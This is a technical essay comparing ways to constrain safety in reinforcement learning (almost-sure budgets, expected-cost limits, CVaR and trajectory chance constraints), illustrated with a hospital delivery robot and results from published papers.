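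Suppose the robot has a budget of two unsafe steps per trip. It may drive fast past a doorway when it has one or two left, but when it has none left it must choose actions certain to be safe. The right speed at a doorway therefore depends on how many unsafe steps the robot has already taken on that trip.

A policy that ignores this history can do much worse. Suppose the budget is 1 and a trip has two stretches. The first has a cost of 1 with probability one half, whatever the robot does. On the second, driving fast saves ten seconds and has a cost of 1, while driving slowly has no cost. A robot that keeps track of its budget can drive fast whenever the first stretch had no cost, which saves five seconds on average. Without that record, it must always drive slowly, because driving fast would sometimes exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies that ignore the cost history can be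 arbitrarily far from the best policy, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

The Sauté method enforces the budget by assigning an infinite cost to every step at which z_t is negative. An ordinary learning algorithm can then minimise the expected cost without a separate constraint. If the best policy for this modified problem has a finite expected cost, it is also the best policy among those that stay within budget at every step with probability one. This guarantee applies only to the solution of the modified problem, and Sootla and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

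In practice, the algorithm uses a finite penalty n instead of an infinite one, so it discourages going over budget without ruling it out. With n = 200, a one-in-a-million chance of being over budget at some step adds only 0.0002 to that step's expected cost, which a small gain in performance could outweigh. In theory, a larger n should help. In the double-pendulum tests, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outliers with high safety costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced additional outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

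### Why hard budgets are hard to plan for

McMahan and Zhu study a closely related limit, which they call an anytime constraint:

P(c_1 + … + c_t ≤ B for every t) = 1

If costs are never negative, an anytime constraint is the same as an almost-sure limit on the total cost. But the constraint also allows negative costs, such as refuelling. A car with a 40-litre tank that needs 50 litres to reach a filling station breaks the anytime constraint, even if it then refuels enough to bring its net use below 40 litres.

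Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, even when the costs and transitions are known and nothing is random. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step, the system takes or leaves one item. The item's value is the reward, and its weight is the cost. An efficient method for all anytime constraints would therefore also solve the knapsack problem efficiently.

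The difficulty depends on how many running totals are possible. If the hospital robot may have at most two unsafe steps, it only has to track whether 2, 1 or 0 remain, which at most triples the number of states. If costs can be arbitrary decimals, every sequence of actions may give a different total. With two actions and 15 steps there can be 2^15 = 32,768 totals, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for a problem of that size. With 100 steps there can be about 10^30 totals.

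Their approximation rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, so that many totals coincide. In their tests, it planned 100 steps in about two seconds, with a guarantee that the total cost would never exceed the budget by more than 10%. Planning with a budget small enough to absorb this excess keeps the system within the real one, but may greatly reduce the reward. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) removes this drawback for a single constraint. Its method instead fixes a target for the reward and minimises the cost, and it finds a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

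If the robot has two constraints, such as one budget for near misses and another for battery power, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard in general. McMahan and Zhu also leave open how to learn a policy under an anytime constraint without violating it during learning.

### When no policy is safe enough

An almost-sure constraint rules out every policy if each one has some chance of an unsafe outcome, however small. In the earlier example with normally distributed distances, the chance of coming within half a metre of someone is less than one in 10^50 at an average distance of two metres. That is negligible in practice, but it isn't zero, so the constraint is violated just as it would be if the chance were one half.

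The same problem affects the Sauté theorem, which requires a policy with a finite expected cost. Sootla and colleagues also require the transitions to vary smoothly, and they mention normally distributed transitions as an example. But if such noise can carry the system over budget from any state, every policy has a positive chance of an infinite cost, so every policy's expected cost is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply.

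### What clean records can prove

Data can't confirm a probability of one either. In the counting test, n clean trips gave an upper bound of 1 − δ^(1/n) on the chance of an unsafe trip. With δ = 5% and a large n, this is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 clean trips, the engineers can rule out rates above about 0.0003, but not lower ones. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million trips a year would have about 300 unsafe trips. To rule out rates above one in a million, they would need about three million clean trips. One unsafe trip can refute a claim of certainty, but no number of clean trips can prove it.

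The bound is weaker if the 10,000 samples are steps, because they then make up only 100 trips of 100 steps. 100 clean trips are still consistent with a rate as high as about 3% per trip.

Sootla and colleagues describe some of their policies as safe with probability one. For most methods, they trained with five random seeds and tested the resulting policies on 100 trajectories each. A policy with no failures in 100 trajectories could still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. Pooling all 500 trajectories lowers this limit to 0.6%, but that applies to the average over five different policies, and one of them could be worse. Their theorem supports a stronger claim than these tests do, but only for an exact solution of the modified problem.

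### Limits on the world

Defenders of step limits can reply that certainty has to come from facts about the system, not from counting trips. If disturbances have a known maximum, a safe policy may exist. Suppose nobody in the corridor moves faster than 2 metres per second, and the robot can stop within one second and 0.3 metres. If it brakes whenever someone is within 2.8 metres, nobody can come closer than half a metre before it has stopped. The engineers can measure the braking distance, but the limit on people's speed is an assumption that a running child could exceed.

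Noise here means noise in the world. Errors in the readings can be unbounded, as in the proof by Murali and colleagues, because they affect only the robot's estimate of a state and so contribute to δ. Some theorems, however, require bounded reading errors. For example, one version of MASE models them as normally distributed, but its safety theorem assumes that they never exceed a fixed size.

A learner can use known structure instead of exact probabilities. For example, the learner of Shi and colleagues needs a list of possible next states, and a limit on disturbances can supply it. If no push can move the robot more than one square, squares farther than that from its intended position can't be next states.

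A backup policy covers situations in which no ordinary action passes the safety check. MASE assumes an emergency stop that can always return the system from any state to its starting state. If MASE reaches a state where no action passes the check, it uses the stop and penalises the action that led there. The penalty is larger when the cost estimates are more certain, because the stop is then less likely to have been a false alarm. If the stop always works and the uncertainty margins are valid, then with probability at least 1 − δ no step exceeds its limit, even during training.

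Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues tested MASE on simulated robots in Safety Gym, a standard set of safety tasks, with a total cost budget of 20 per episode. MASE stayed within budget in every episode, including during training, while Sauté RL exceeded it in some. After long training on one of the tasks, MASE earned less reward than the other methods. The researchers attribute this to overcautious margins, which trigger the stop too often and limit exploration.

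The stop must also be possible in the real system. In a simulator, it is a reset. In a level corridor, the robot could brake and wait for a member of staff to take it back to the pharmacy. On the steep ramp, the robot is too heavy to stop itself, so someone would have to be close enough to catch it.

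## The case for limiting expected cost

Some harms matter because of their total over many trips. Each trip wears the hospital robot's tyres and uses electricity, and an easy trip makes up for a hard one. Suppose a trip uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 10,000 independent trips, the robot uses about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, with a standard deviation of 10, so limiting the average in effect limits the electricity bill. Minor errors, such as leaving a parcel on the wrong desk, can add up in the same way.

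Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) consider a transmitter that can send at high or low power. High power makes a successful transmission more likely, which reduces delay. The aim is to minimise delay subject to limits on both average and peak power. Limiting average power conserves the battery, which runs down with total use, while limiting peak power guards against a single surge overloading a circuit. The standard reference on such problems is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, says it covers controllers with several aims, such as low delay and high throughput.

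Expected cost is also easy to calculate, because expectations add up:

E[C] = E[c_1] + … + E[c_H]

This holds whether or not the steps are independent, so the engineers don't need to know how unsafe steps cluster. Wachi and colleagues say this constraint is popular partly because the expected total cost has the same mathematical form as the expected total reward. Methods for one therefore carry over to the other.

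### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

If the engineers know the transition probabilities, they can find the best policy with a linear programme, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Its variables form the policy's occupancy measure, where q_h(s, a) is the probability that the robot is in state s at step h and takes action a. If 30% of trips are at the lifts at step 40, and the robot drives fast on a third of those, then q_40(lifts, fast) = 0.1.

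The expected total cost is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of

q_h(s, a) · c_h(s, a)

and the expected total reward is the same sum with r_h in place of c_h. Both are linear in q, although they depend on the policy itself in a more complicated way.

The numbers q_h(s, a) must describe something a robot could do. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) lists the conditions. They can't be negative, at step 1 they must match the probabilities of the starting states, and at every later step they must satisfy

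Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_(s′,a′) P(s | s′, a′) · q_(h−1)(s′, a′)

The left side is the probability of being in state s at step h. The right side adds up the ways of getting there from step h − 1. The linear programme maximises expected reward subject to these conditions and one more, E[C] ≤ d. As *DOPE* (2021) explains, the solution then gives the policy directly:

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_(a′) q_h(s, a′)

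At the lifts, this is 0.1/0.3, so the robot drives fast a third of the time.

With 50 states, two actions and 100 steps, the programme has 10,000 variables, 5,000 equations and one budget constraint, which standard software can handle easily. But planning becomes NP-hard if the budget must hold almost surely.

The robot also doesn't have to remember how much of its budget it has spent. Any policy with memory has an occupancy measure, and the division above turns that measure into a policy without memory. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves, for discounted problems, that the new policy has the same occupancy measure as the old one, and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

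### Why the best policy may randomise

Suppose the robot can cross the entrance hall or go round it. Crossing saves 60 seconds but leads to 0.8 unsafe steps on average, while going round leads to 0.2. With a budget of d = 0.5, a robot that always takes the same route must go round, and saves no time. If it crosses on a random half of its trips, its expected cost is exactly 0.5 and it saves 30 seconds on average.

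With a single budget, the robot needs to choose at random in at most one state at one step. The linear programme has one equation for each state at each step, plus the budget constraint, and it always has an optimal solution with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Each state that the robot can reach at a given step uses at least one of these variables, one for each action it might take there, so at most one variable is left for an extra action. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, K constraints never require randomising in more than K states. For discounted rewards, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that K constraints require at most K more actions than a policy without randomness uses.

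Even one random choice may be hard to defend to a patient in the hall who was worse off because of it. The blog post mentions accountability and explainability as reasons to avoid randomness, but banning randomness makes the problem much harder. With two constraints, even deciding whether any non-random policy satisfies both is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every place on a map exactly once. The robot earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves its starting place. An upper and a lower limit together require its discounted total reward to equal that of a robot that returns every N steps, where N is the number of places. A non-random policy can achieve this only by visiting all N places before it returns.

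### A price on cost

Many learning algorithms turn the limit into a price. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

where R is the total reward and the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the solution of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc and no constraint. The algorithm raises λ when the expected cost is over budget and lowers it when the expected cost is under budget.

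In the hall example, crossing scores 60 − 0.8λ and going round scores −0.2λ, so the two are equal when λ is 100 seconds per unsafe step. If λ is lower, the robot always crosses and goes over budget. If λ is higher, it always goes round. At λ = 100, both routes and all mixtures of them score the same, so no value of λ singles out the half-and-half mixture. The blog post simulates a similar problem with an update scheme common in research papers, in which λ changes slowly and the policy changes quickly. The policy keeps swinging between the two extremes. One solution is to mix the policies from many rounds of updates, as the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* does. If the engineers tolerate small violations, that algorithm needs about as many episodes as learning without a constraint.

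The value of λ also shows how much time the limit adds. If the engineers raise the budget from 0.50 to 0.51, the robot can cross on about an additional 1.7% of its trips, which saves λ × 0.01, or one second, on average.

The engineers could fix a penalty for violations in advance instead of setting a budget, but the right penalty is hard to guess. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. A standard algorithm with a fixed penalty did about as well as their constrained method, but only when the penalty was suitable. They report that the right penalty depends heavily on the task and that it is unclear how to choose it in advance.

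### What the average leaves out

The limit E[C] ≤ d guarantees that the robot takes at most d unsafe steps per trip, averaged over the trip's chance events. This bound on the average applies to every trip the robot makes with that policy, but the actual number of unsafe steps on a particular trip may exceed d.

In a more extreme version of the earlier pair of policies, policy A has 100 unsafe steps out of 100 on 1% of trips and none on the other trips. Under policy B, every trip has exactly one unsafe step. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, but the chance of an unsafe trip is 1% under A and 100% under B.

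If the cost measures wear, it is right to treat A and B as equal. Over a million independent trips, B causes a million units of wear, and A causes a million, give or take about 10,000. If an unsafe step puts a patient in danger, the difference between the policies matters. Policy B illustrates an objection from *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023): a limit on cumulative cost allows violations on every trajectory, as long as their total stays under the threshold.

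Policy A could be a mixture in which the robot chooses at random, before each trip, between a careful policy with no unsafe steps and a reckless one that is unsafe at every step. If it picks the reckless policy 1% of the time, its expected cost is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1. The careful trips lower the average but don't protect the people the robot meets on a reckless trip. If the reckless policy saves enough time, the solution to the linear programme will be such a mixture, since it requires only one random choice.

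Something similar can happen within a trip. In the earlier example with a budget of 1, the first of two stretches has a cost of 1 on half of all trips, and driving fast on the second adds another 1. A robot that tracks its budget drives fast only if the first stretch had no cost. Another robot ignores the first stretch and drives fast on a random half of its trips. It has the same expected cost, 1, and saves the same five seconds on average, but its cost is twice the budget on a quarter of its trips. McMahan and Zhu use a similar example to show that the best policy under an expected-cost limit can exceed the budget by an arbitrarily large amount.

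A robot, like the double-pendulum policies, can meet an average limit while being less safe in some situations than in others. Suppose half of all trips take place at night, when the hall is empty and neither route has any unsafe steps. A robot that always crosses now has an expected cost of 0.4, within the limit of 0.5, although its daytime trips still average 0.8. If the hospital cancels the night trips, the same daytime behaviour breaks the limit. The best action by day therefore depends on how often the robot drives at night. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a limit on expected frequencies can even make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal policy should be optimal from whatever state the system has reached.

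### From expected cost to a chance

Engineers who care about unsafe trips can still use an expected-cost limit if they make it strict enough. Markov's inequality states that for a cost C that is never negative and any k above zero,

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k

When C counts unsafe steps and k is 1, this is the union bound. The proof is much the same for any k, because trips with a cost of at least k contribute at least k·P(C ≥ k) to the average cost.

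As before, a limit of E[C] ≤ 0.01 guarantees that at most 1% of trips are unsafe. But it also rejects policy A, whose chance of an unsafe trip is exactly 1%, because the policy's expected cost is 100 times the limit. As with the loose cable, the unsafe steps occur together, and the expected cost alone doesn't show this.

There is also a bound in the other direction. An unsafe trip has at most 100 unsafe steps, so any policy with at most a 1% chance of an unsafe trip has an expected cost of at most 1. The 1% limit on trips therefore lies between two expected-cost limits:

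E[C] ≤ 0.01 implies P(unsafe trip) ≤ 1%, which implies E[C] ≤ 1

The engineers can solve the linear programme for both budgets, and the best reward under the 1% limit lies between the two results. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain use this to bound the reward lost by using the stricter budget. For the robot, the loss is at most 0.99λ, where λ is the marginal reward per extra expected unsafe step allowed, measured at the budget of 0.01. If λ is 100 seconds, the loss is at most 99 seconds per trip. The bound is larger when the constraint is harder to satisfy.

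Discounting weakens the conversion because late unsafe steps count for less in the total. Mestres and colleagues calculate that, with 100 steps and γ = 0.99, a discounted limit intended to keep the chance of an unsafe trip below 1% guarantees only that it stays below about 1.7%, unless the engineers tighten the limit. They still trained their robots with a discounted expected-cost limit, because training directly on the chance of an unsafe trip tended to stall.

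Another way to tighten the limit uses the spread of the total cost. *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)* (2021) suggests lowering the budget for the expected cost from d to d − 3S, where S is the standard deviation of a trajectory's cost. If the costs are normally distributed, only about 0.1% of trajectories then exceed d. Without that assumption, Cantelli's inequality gives a much weaker bound:

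P(C ≥ mean + k standard deviations) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²)

For k = 3 the bound is 10%, and a bound of 1% requires a margin of almost ten standard deviations. Policy A shows that the inequality can't be improved. Its cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, so its bad trips, with a cost of 100, are 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses a Cantelli constraint to train policies that keep the probability of exceeding a given cost below a limit.

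A stricter budget can also remove most of the benefit of acting. In the example with two stretches, the engineers must cut the expected-cost budget to 0.5 to keep a robot without memory within a total of 1 on every trip, and the robot then saves no time.

### Weighting costs by severity

Defenders of expected cost can reply that policies A and B look alike only because every unsafe step has a cost of 1. The engineers could instead assign a cost of 1 to passing someone at 0.4 metres and 50 to touching them. Suppose one policy touches a person on one trip in 100, and another passes someone at 0.4 metres on every second trip. Both have an expected cost of 0.5 per trip, which is correct if one contact is as bad as 50 near misses. If the engineers think contact is worse than that, they can raise its cost to 500, which raises the first policy's expected cost to 5.

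By contrast, a 1% limit on unsafe trips would allow the policy that hits people and reject the one that never touches anyone, if both events count as unsafe. McMahan and Zhu make the related criticism that a limit on the chance of going over budget does not discourage further cost once a trajectory is over.

Someone still has to choose the weights, and a weight for each kind of step can't make a tenth near miss count more than the first unless the state includes a count of earlier near misses. With enough memory in the state, an expected cost can represent any numerical score for a whole trip. For example, the chance of an unsafe trip is the expected cost when the first unsafe step has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. Both sides are therefore limiting an expected cost, and they disagree about which events should count toward it.

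### Limiting the average of the worst trips

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) keeps the original costs but averages only the worst trips. If α is the share of trips to include,

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of trips doesn't exceed. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is 100. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost. It therefore covers the range between an expected-cost limit and an almost-sure one. Some papers instead use α for the share of trips they leave out.

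For policy A, the worst 10% of trips consist of the 1% with a cost of 100 and another 9% with no cost, so the CVaR is 10. For policy B it is 1. A CVaR limit of 5 would admit B and reject A, while a 1% limit on unsafe trips would admit A and reject B. CVaR depends on both how common harmful trips are and how bad they are. This fits *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which defines risk as both the likelihood and the magnitude of harm.

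A limit on CVaR implies a limit on the probability of a high cost. If the worst 1% of trips have an average cost of at most k, then at most 1% of trips have a cost above k. Tangri and Calliess note that people in finance often prefer CVaR to the probability itself because it gives a conservative bound and is easier to work with. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) applies a CVaR limit to the total cost of an episode. The robot incurs a cost when it comes dangerously close to an obstacle, and the episode ends if it comes closer still.

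CVaR is harder to plan for than the mean. Whether a trip is among the worst depends on its total cost, so the robot generally has to track its running total again. The basic linear programme is no longer enough, because an occupancy measure gives the average number of visits to each state but not how those visits combine into trips.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the worst episodes of five standard algorithms that limit expected cost. They used three simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode and tested each trained policy on 100 episodes. The worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The mean cost met the budget in only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, so most of these results come from algorithms that missed even their own limit. The clearest evidence against relying on the mean is the one combination that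 met the budget, in which CPO had a mean cost of 19 but its worst episodes averaged 139.

They then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including limits based on CVaR and a remaining budget in the state, on navigation tasks with many hazards. None brought the worst episodes within the budget. As the penalties rose, the robots almost stopped earning reward, but the average cost of the worst episodes on the main task stayed above about 130.

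On two locomotion tasks, where the cost came from moving too fast, several methods brought the worst 10% within budget while keeping a high reward, including an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower budget for the mean. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tasks differ in how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A simulated runner can slow down slightly and still run far, but in the navigation tasks, safe episodes were either rare or earned little.

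## The case for limiting the chance of an unsafe trajectory

A mission with a definite end usually counts as a success if it reaches that end without a failure. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators had to decide whether to correct each spacecraft's course. Ono and colleagues report that the operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. They didn't need a separate limit for each second of the descent. If they had required certainty, neither rover could have landed.

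The hospital robot's 1% limit likewise applies to each trip separately, and the hospital can compare it directly with the record of its human porters.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain add that engineers only have to define the safe states and choose ε, whereas an expected-cost limit often requires them to design a cost function and tune its threshold. Ideally, every possible trajectory would be safe, but Chen and colleagues settle for a high probability of safety because that aim is so ambitious. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful than one on each step for tasks of finite length. Per-step limits are popular for endless tasks because, under mild assumptions, the chance of staying safe forever is zero.

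### Charging only for the first failure

The standard methods for MDPs need rewards and costs that add up over the steps, but the chance of an unsafe trip doesn't add up this way. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) attributes this to the correlation between steps. If a trip became unsafe at step 12, step 60 can't make it unsafe again, but the robot's position, speed and distance from people at step 60 aren't enough to tell whether that happened.

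The solution is to add the missing fact to the state. Let F_h be a flag that is 1 if any step before step h was unsafe and 0 otherwise. It starts at 0, and after each step the robot updates it by

F_(h+1) = max(F_h, c_h)

where c_h is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one, as before. Once the flag is 1, it stays at 1 until the end of the trip. The engineers then replace c_h with a new cost:

k_h = (1 − F_h) · c_h

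This is 1 only if step h is unsafe and every earlier step was safe. Suppose steps 12, 13 and 40 are unsafe. The ordinary total cost is 3. Under the new rule, step 12 costs 1 because the flag is still 0, and steps 13 and 40 cost nothing. The new total is therefore 1 for every unsafe trip and 0 for every safe one. The average of a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

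E[k_1 + … + k_H] = P(trip unsafe)

This is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other. The loose cable makes all 100 steps unsafe on one trip in 1,000, so the expected ordinary cost is 0.1, while the expected new cost is 0.001, which is the true probability that a trip is unsafe.

Once the MDP's state includes the flag, a trajectory limit becomes an expected-cost limit with a budget of ε, so the methods for expected costs apply. The linear programme with 50 states, two actions and 100 steps grows from 10,000 variables to 20,000, because each state now has a flagged and an unflagged version. In *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024) prove that such a programme gives an optimal policy. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) also write the probability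 of entering an error state as a cumulative return. Their learning algorithm weighs this risk against the ordinary return, and they used it to control a feed tank with random inflows.

If the engineers discounted the new cost by 0.99 per step, an unsafe step at the end of the trip would count as only 0.37 of a failure. Cordiano and colleagues therefore discount the performance objective but not the cost of the first failure. The relative weight of the two then changes during the run, so they also add the current discount factor to the state.

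### What the policy has to remember

The reduction works only if the policy can depend on the flag. Suppose a trip has two stretches and ε is 10%. The first stretch is unsafe on 10% of trips, whatever the robot does. On the second, driving fast saves ten seconds but has a 10% chance of being unsafe, while driving slowly is always safe. A robot that sees the flag can drive slowly after a safe first stretch and fast after an unsafe one. It saves one second per trip on average, and its risk stays at 10% because it drives fast only on trips that are already unsafe. A robot that can't see the flag must always drive slowly, since any chance of driving fast would raise its risk above 10%. The time saved comes entirely from trips that are already unsafe, which leads to the main objection to this kind of limit.

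The robot must also detect its own failures. If its sensor doesn't register a near miss, the flag stays at 0, and the policy is more cautious than necessary for the rest of the trip.

One flag is enough when a single unsafe step makes the trip unsafe. If the hospital tolerated two near misses per trip and treated the third as a failure, the robot would have to count them. If each step had its own cost, it would have to track the remaining budget. Lu and Yi do this for a limit on the total discounted cost. Let q(s, b, h) be the chance of overspending by the end of the run, starting from state s at step h with budget b. For a given policy,

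q(s, b, h) = Σ_(s′) P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − charge, h + 1)

where a is the action the policy takes in state s with budget b. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is overspent and 0 if it isn't, and the formula gives all the earlier values by working backwards.

To keep the number of possible budgets finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and every charge up. The rounded budget then runs out whenever the real one does, but it can also run out when the real one doesn't. With a budget of 1 and a rounding unit of 0.1, three costs of 0.33 total 0.99, within the budget, but each is charged as 0.4, for a total of 1.2. A policy whose cost often ends just below the limit may therefore meet the real constraint but fail the rounded one.

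### Comparison with the union bound

Ono and colleagues used an older method that needs no flag. It limits the expected number of unsafe steps to ε. By Boole's inequality, this keeps the chance of an unsafe trajectory at or below ε, but it can count one failure many times. They tested the method on a path-planning problem with 50 steps and five obstacles, and simulated each policy 10,000 times.

| | Loose limit | Medium limit | Strict limit |
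|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the chance of failure | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the step risks | 8.70% | 0.95% | 0.09% |
| Share of simulated runs that failed | 8.05% | 0.81% | 0.06% |

The difference between the last two rows comes from Boole's inequality and is modest here, although the failure rate under the strict limit is estimated from only about six failures. The sum is also below the limit, partly because no single policy that the method considers reaches it exactly.

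The difference can be much larger when a run continues after a failure. Schmid and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and controls only its direction. On a map where the lowest-cost region was unsafe, they required the vehicle to stay safe with at least 60% probability. The flag method found a policy with an expected cost of 4,122, compared with 5,822 for the older method of Ono and colleagues. In a fishery example, the older method found no policy that met the limit, even though such policies existed.

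Penalizing each unsafe step can also rank policies incorrectly. In an example from the same paper, one policy has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first of three steps and staying unsafe. A second policy has a 20% chance of being unsafe, but only at the last step. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second, so the older method ranks the second policy as safer even though it is twice as likely to produce an unsafe trajectory.

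For the hospital robot, whose trips continue after a near miss, the flag is therefore worth adding.

### How much reward is at stake

The earlier bound on the reward lost by using a strict expected-cost budget comes from a theorem by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain. Let R_strict be the best expected reward when E[C] ≤ ε, and R_trip the best expected reward when P(trip unsafe) ≤ ε. In the robot's terms, their theorem is

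R_strict ≤ R_trip ≤ R_strict + λ · ε · (H − 1)

where λ is again the extra reward per additional expected unsafe step, measured at the strict budget. The left-hand side is the best reward with the strict budget of ε, and the right-hand side is an upper limit on the best reward with the looser budget of Hε.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain conclude that limiting the chance of an unsafe trajectory directly gives a better trade-off between reward and safety than limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. They prove that it is never worse and give an upper bound on the improvement, but the actual improvement depends on how many unsafe steps each unsafe trajectory contains. If there is always exactly one, as in the trolley example, the two limits are the same and there is no improvement. The improvement can be large when failures last for most of a trajectory.

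The same upper bound, λε(H − 1), also applies to the error from replacing the limit on the chance of an unsafe trajectory with a penalty for failure. This error can arise because the policies see only the current state. Schmid and colleagues prove that it vanishes if the policy also sees the flag that records whether a failure has occurred and can choose randomly between two plans before the trajectory begins.

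*Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) proposes a family of constraints between the two limits. Each constraint counts the windows of consecutive steps in which every step is safe. A window of one step gives the limit on unsafe steps, and a window as long as the trip gives the trip limit. A 100-step trip has 91 windows of ten steps, and if on average at least 90.99 of them are safe, the chance of an unsafe trip is at most 1%. Longer windows make the constraint more like the trip limit, but shorter ones make training less noisy.

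However, the guarantee doesn't get steadily less conservative as the window grows from one step to the whole trip. A single unsafe step in the middle of the trip makes ten of the ten-step windows unsafe, so for isolated failures the ten-step version is about ten times too strict, while the one-step and whole-trip versions are exact. Chen and Paternain's training algorithm avoids this problem because it raises or lowers the penalty for failure according to whether whole trajectories were safe.

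### Why the best policy may toss a coin

As with other expected-cost limits, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that it never needs to choose between more than two actions in any state. They call such a policy "flipping-based" because it tosses a biased coin to pick one of the two actions. Both the bias and the two actions depend on the state. Their constraint differs slightly from the robot's in that, whenever the system is in a safe state, it must have a chance of at least 1 − ε of staying safe for the next T steps.

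Suppose the robot is about to pass a doorway with a risk limit of 1%.

| Speed | Seconds saved | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 4 | 1% |
| Fast | 20 | 2% |

If the robot must always drive at the same speed, its best choice is medium, which saves four seconds. If it instead flips a coin to choose between slow and fast, its overall risk is still 1% and it saves ten seconds on average.

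Randomising between at most two actions is enough to get the highest reward within the risk limit. Each action can be plotted as a point, with its risk on one axis and its reward on the other, and randomising gives a weighted average of these points. The best average within the limit lies on the upper edge of the shape that the points span, and every position on that edge is either one action's point or on a line between two of them.

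The coin flip helps only where reward rises more than in proportion to risk. If medium speed saved 12 seconds, the robot should always drive at medium speed. Shen and colleagues prove that no coin flip is needed when ε = 0, because the policy can then use only risk-free actions and can always take the best of them.

A policy can also randomize just once, before the run. The method of Schmid and colleagues finds two policies, one slightly too risky and one safer than necessary, and picks between them at random so that the average risk equals ε. If their risks are 2% and 0.5% and ε is 1%, it picks the safer policy with probability two thirds. The limit then holds only on average over this random choice, and on a third of trips the people in the corridor face a risk of 2%.

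Randomising may also gain very little. In a Mars landing example, Ono and colleagues set a risk limit of 0.1%. Their planner, which doesn't randomise, chose a site with a risk of 0.016% and an expected drive of 644.82 metres to the scientific targets. Another site had a risk of 0.990% and an expected drive of 637.81 metres. Aiming for the riskier site with a probability of about 8.6% would raise the overall risk to the 0.1% limit and shorten the expected drive by only about 60 centimetres.

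### Failing on purpose

An optimiser uses the allowed failure probability ε on the failures that bring the most reward, which may be ones the system could easily have avoided. Once a run has failed, the constraint no longer affects it, because the flag is already at 1 and further unsafe steps don't change it.

In one of Schmid and colleagues' vehicle tests, both methods kept the vehicle out of a restricted area on 90% of runs. When the vehicle did stray into the area, it tended to leave as quickly as possible under the method that penalises every unsafe step. Under the flag method, it carried on through the area, which lowered the average cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

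In the fishery example, the aim was to catch as many fish as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with a probability of at least 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. The optimal policy fished heavily early on and, when the stock was already at high risk, fished for whatever remained. Penalizing every unsafe step did not remove the problem, because the resulting policy still let the stock collapse near the end, when few steps remained to be penalized.

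*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. A system can give up, which has a cost of 0 and counts as unsafe, or try, which has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 25%. Under the standard formulation, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin and try only on heads, which succeeds on 25% of runs, although always trying would succeed on 50%.

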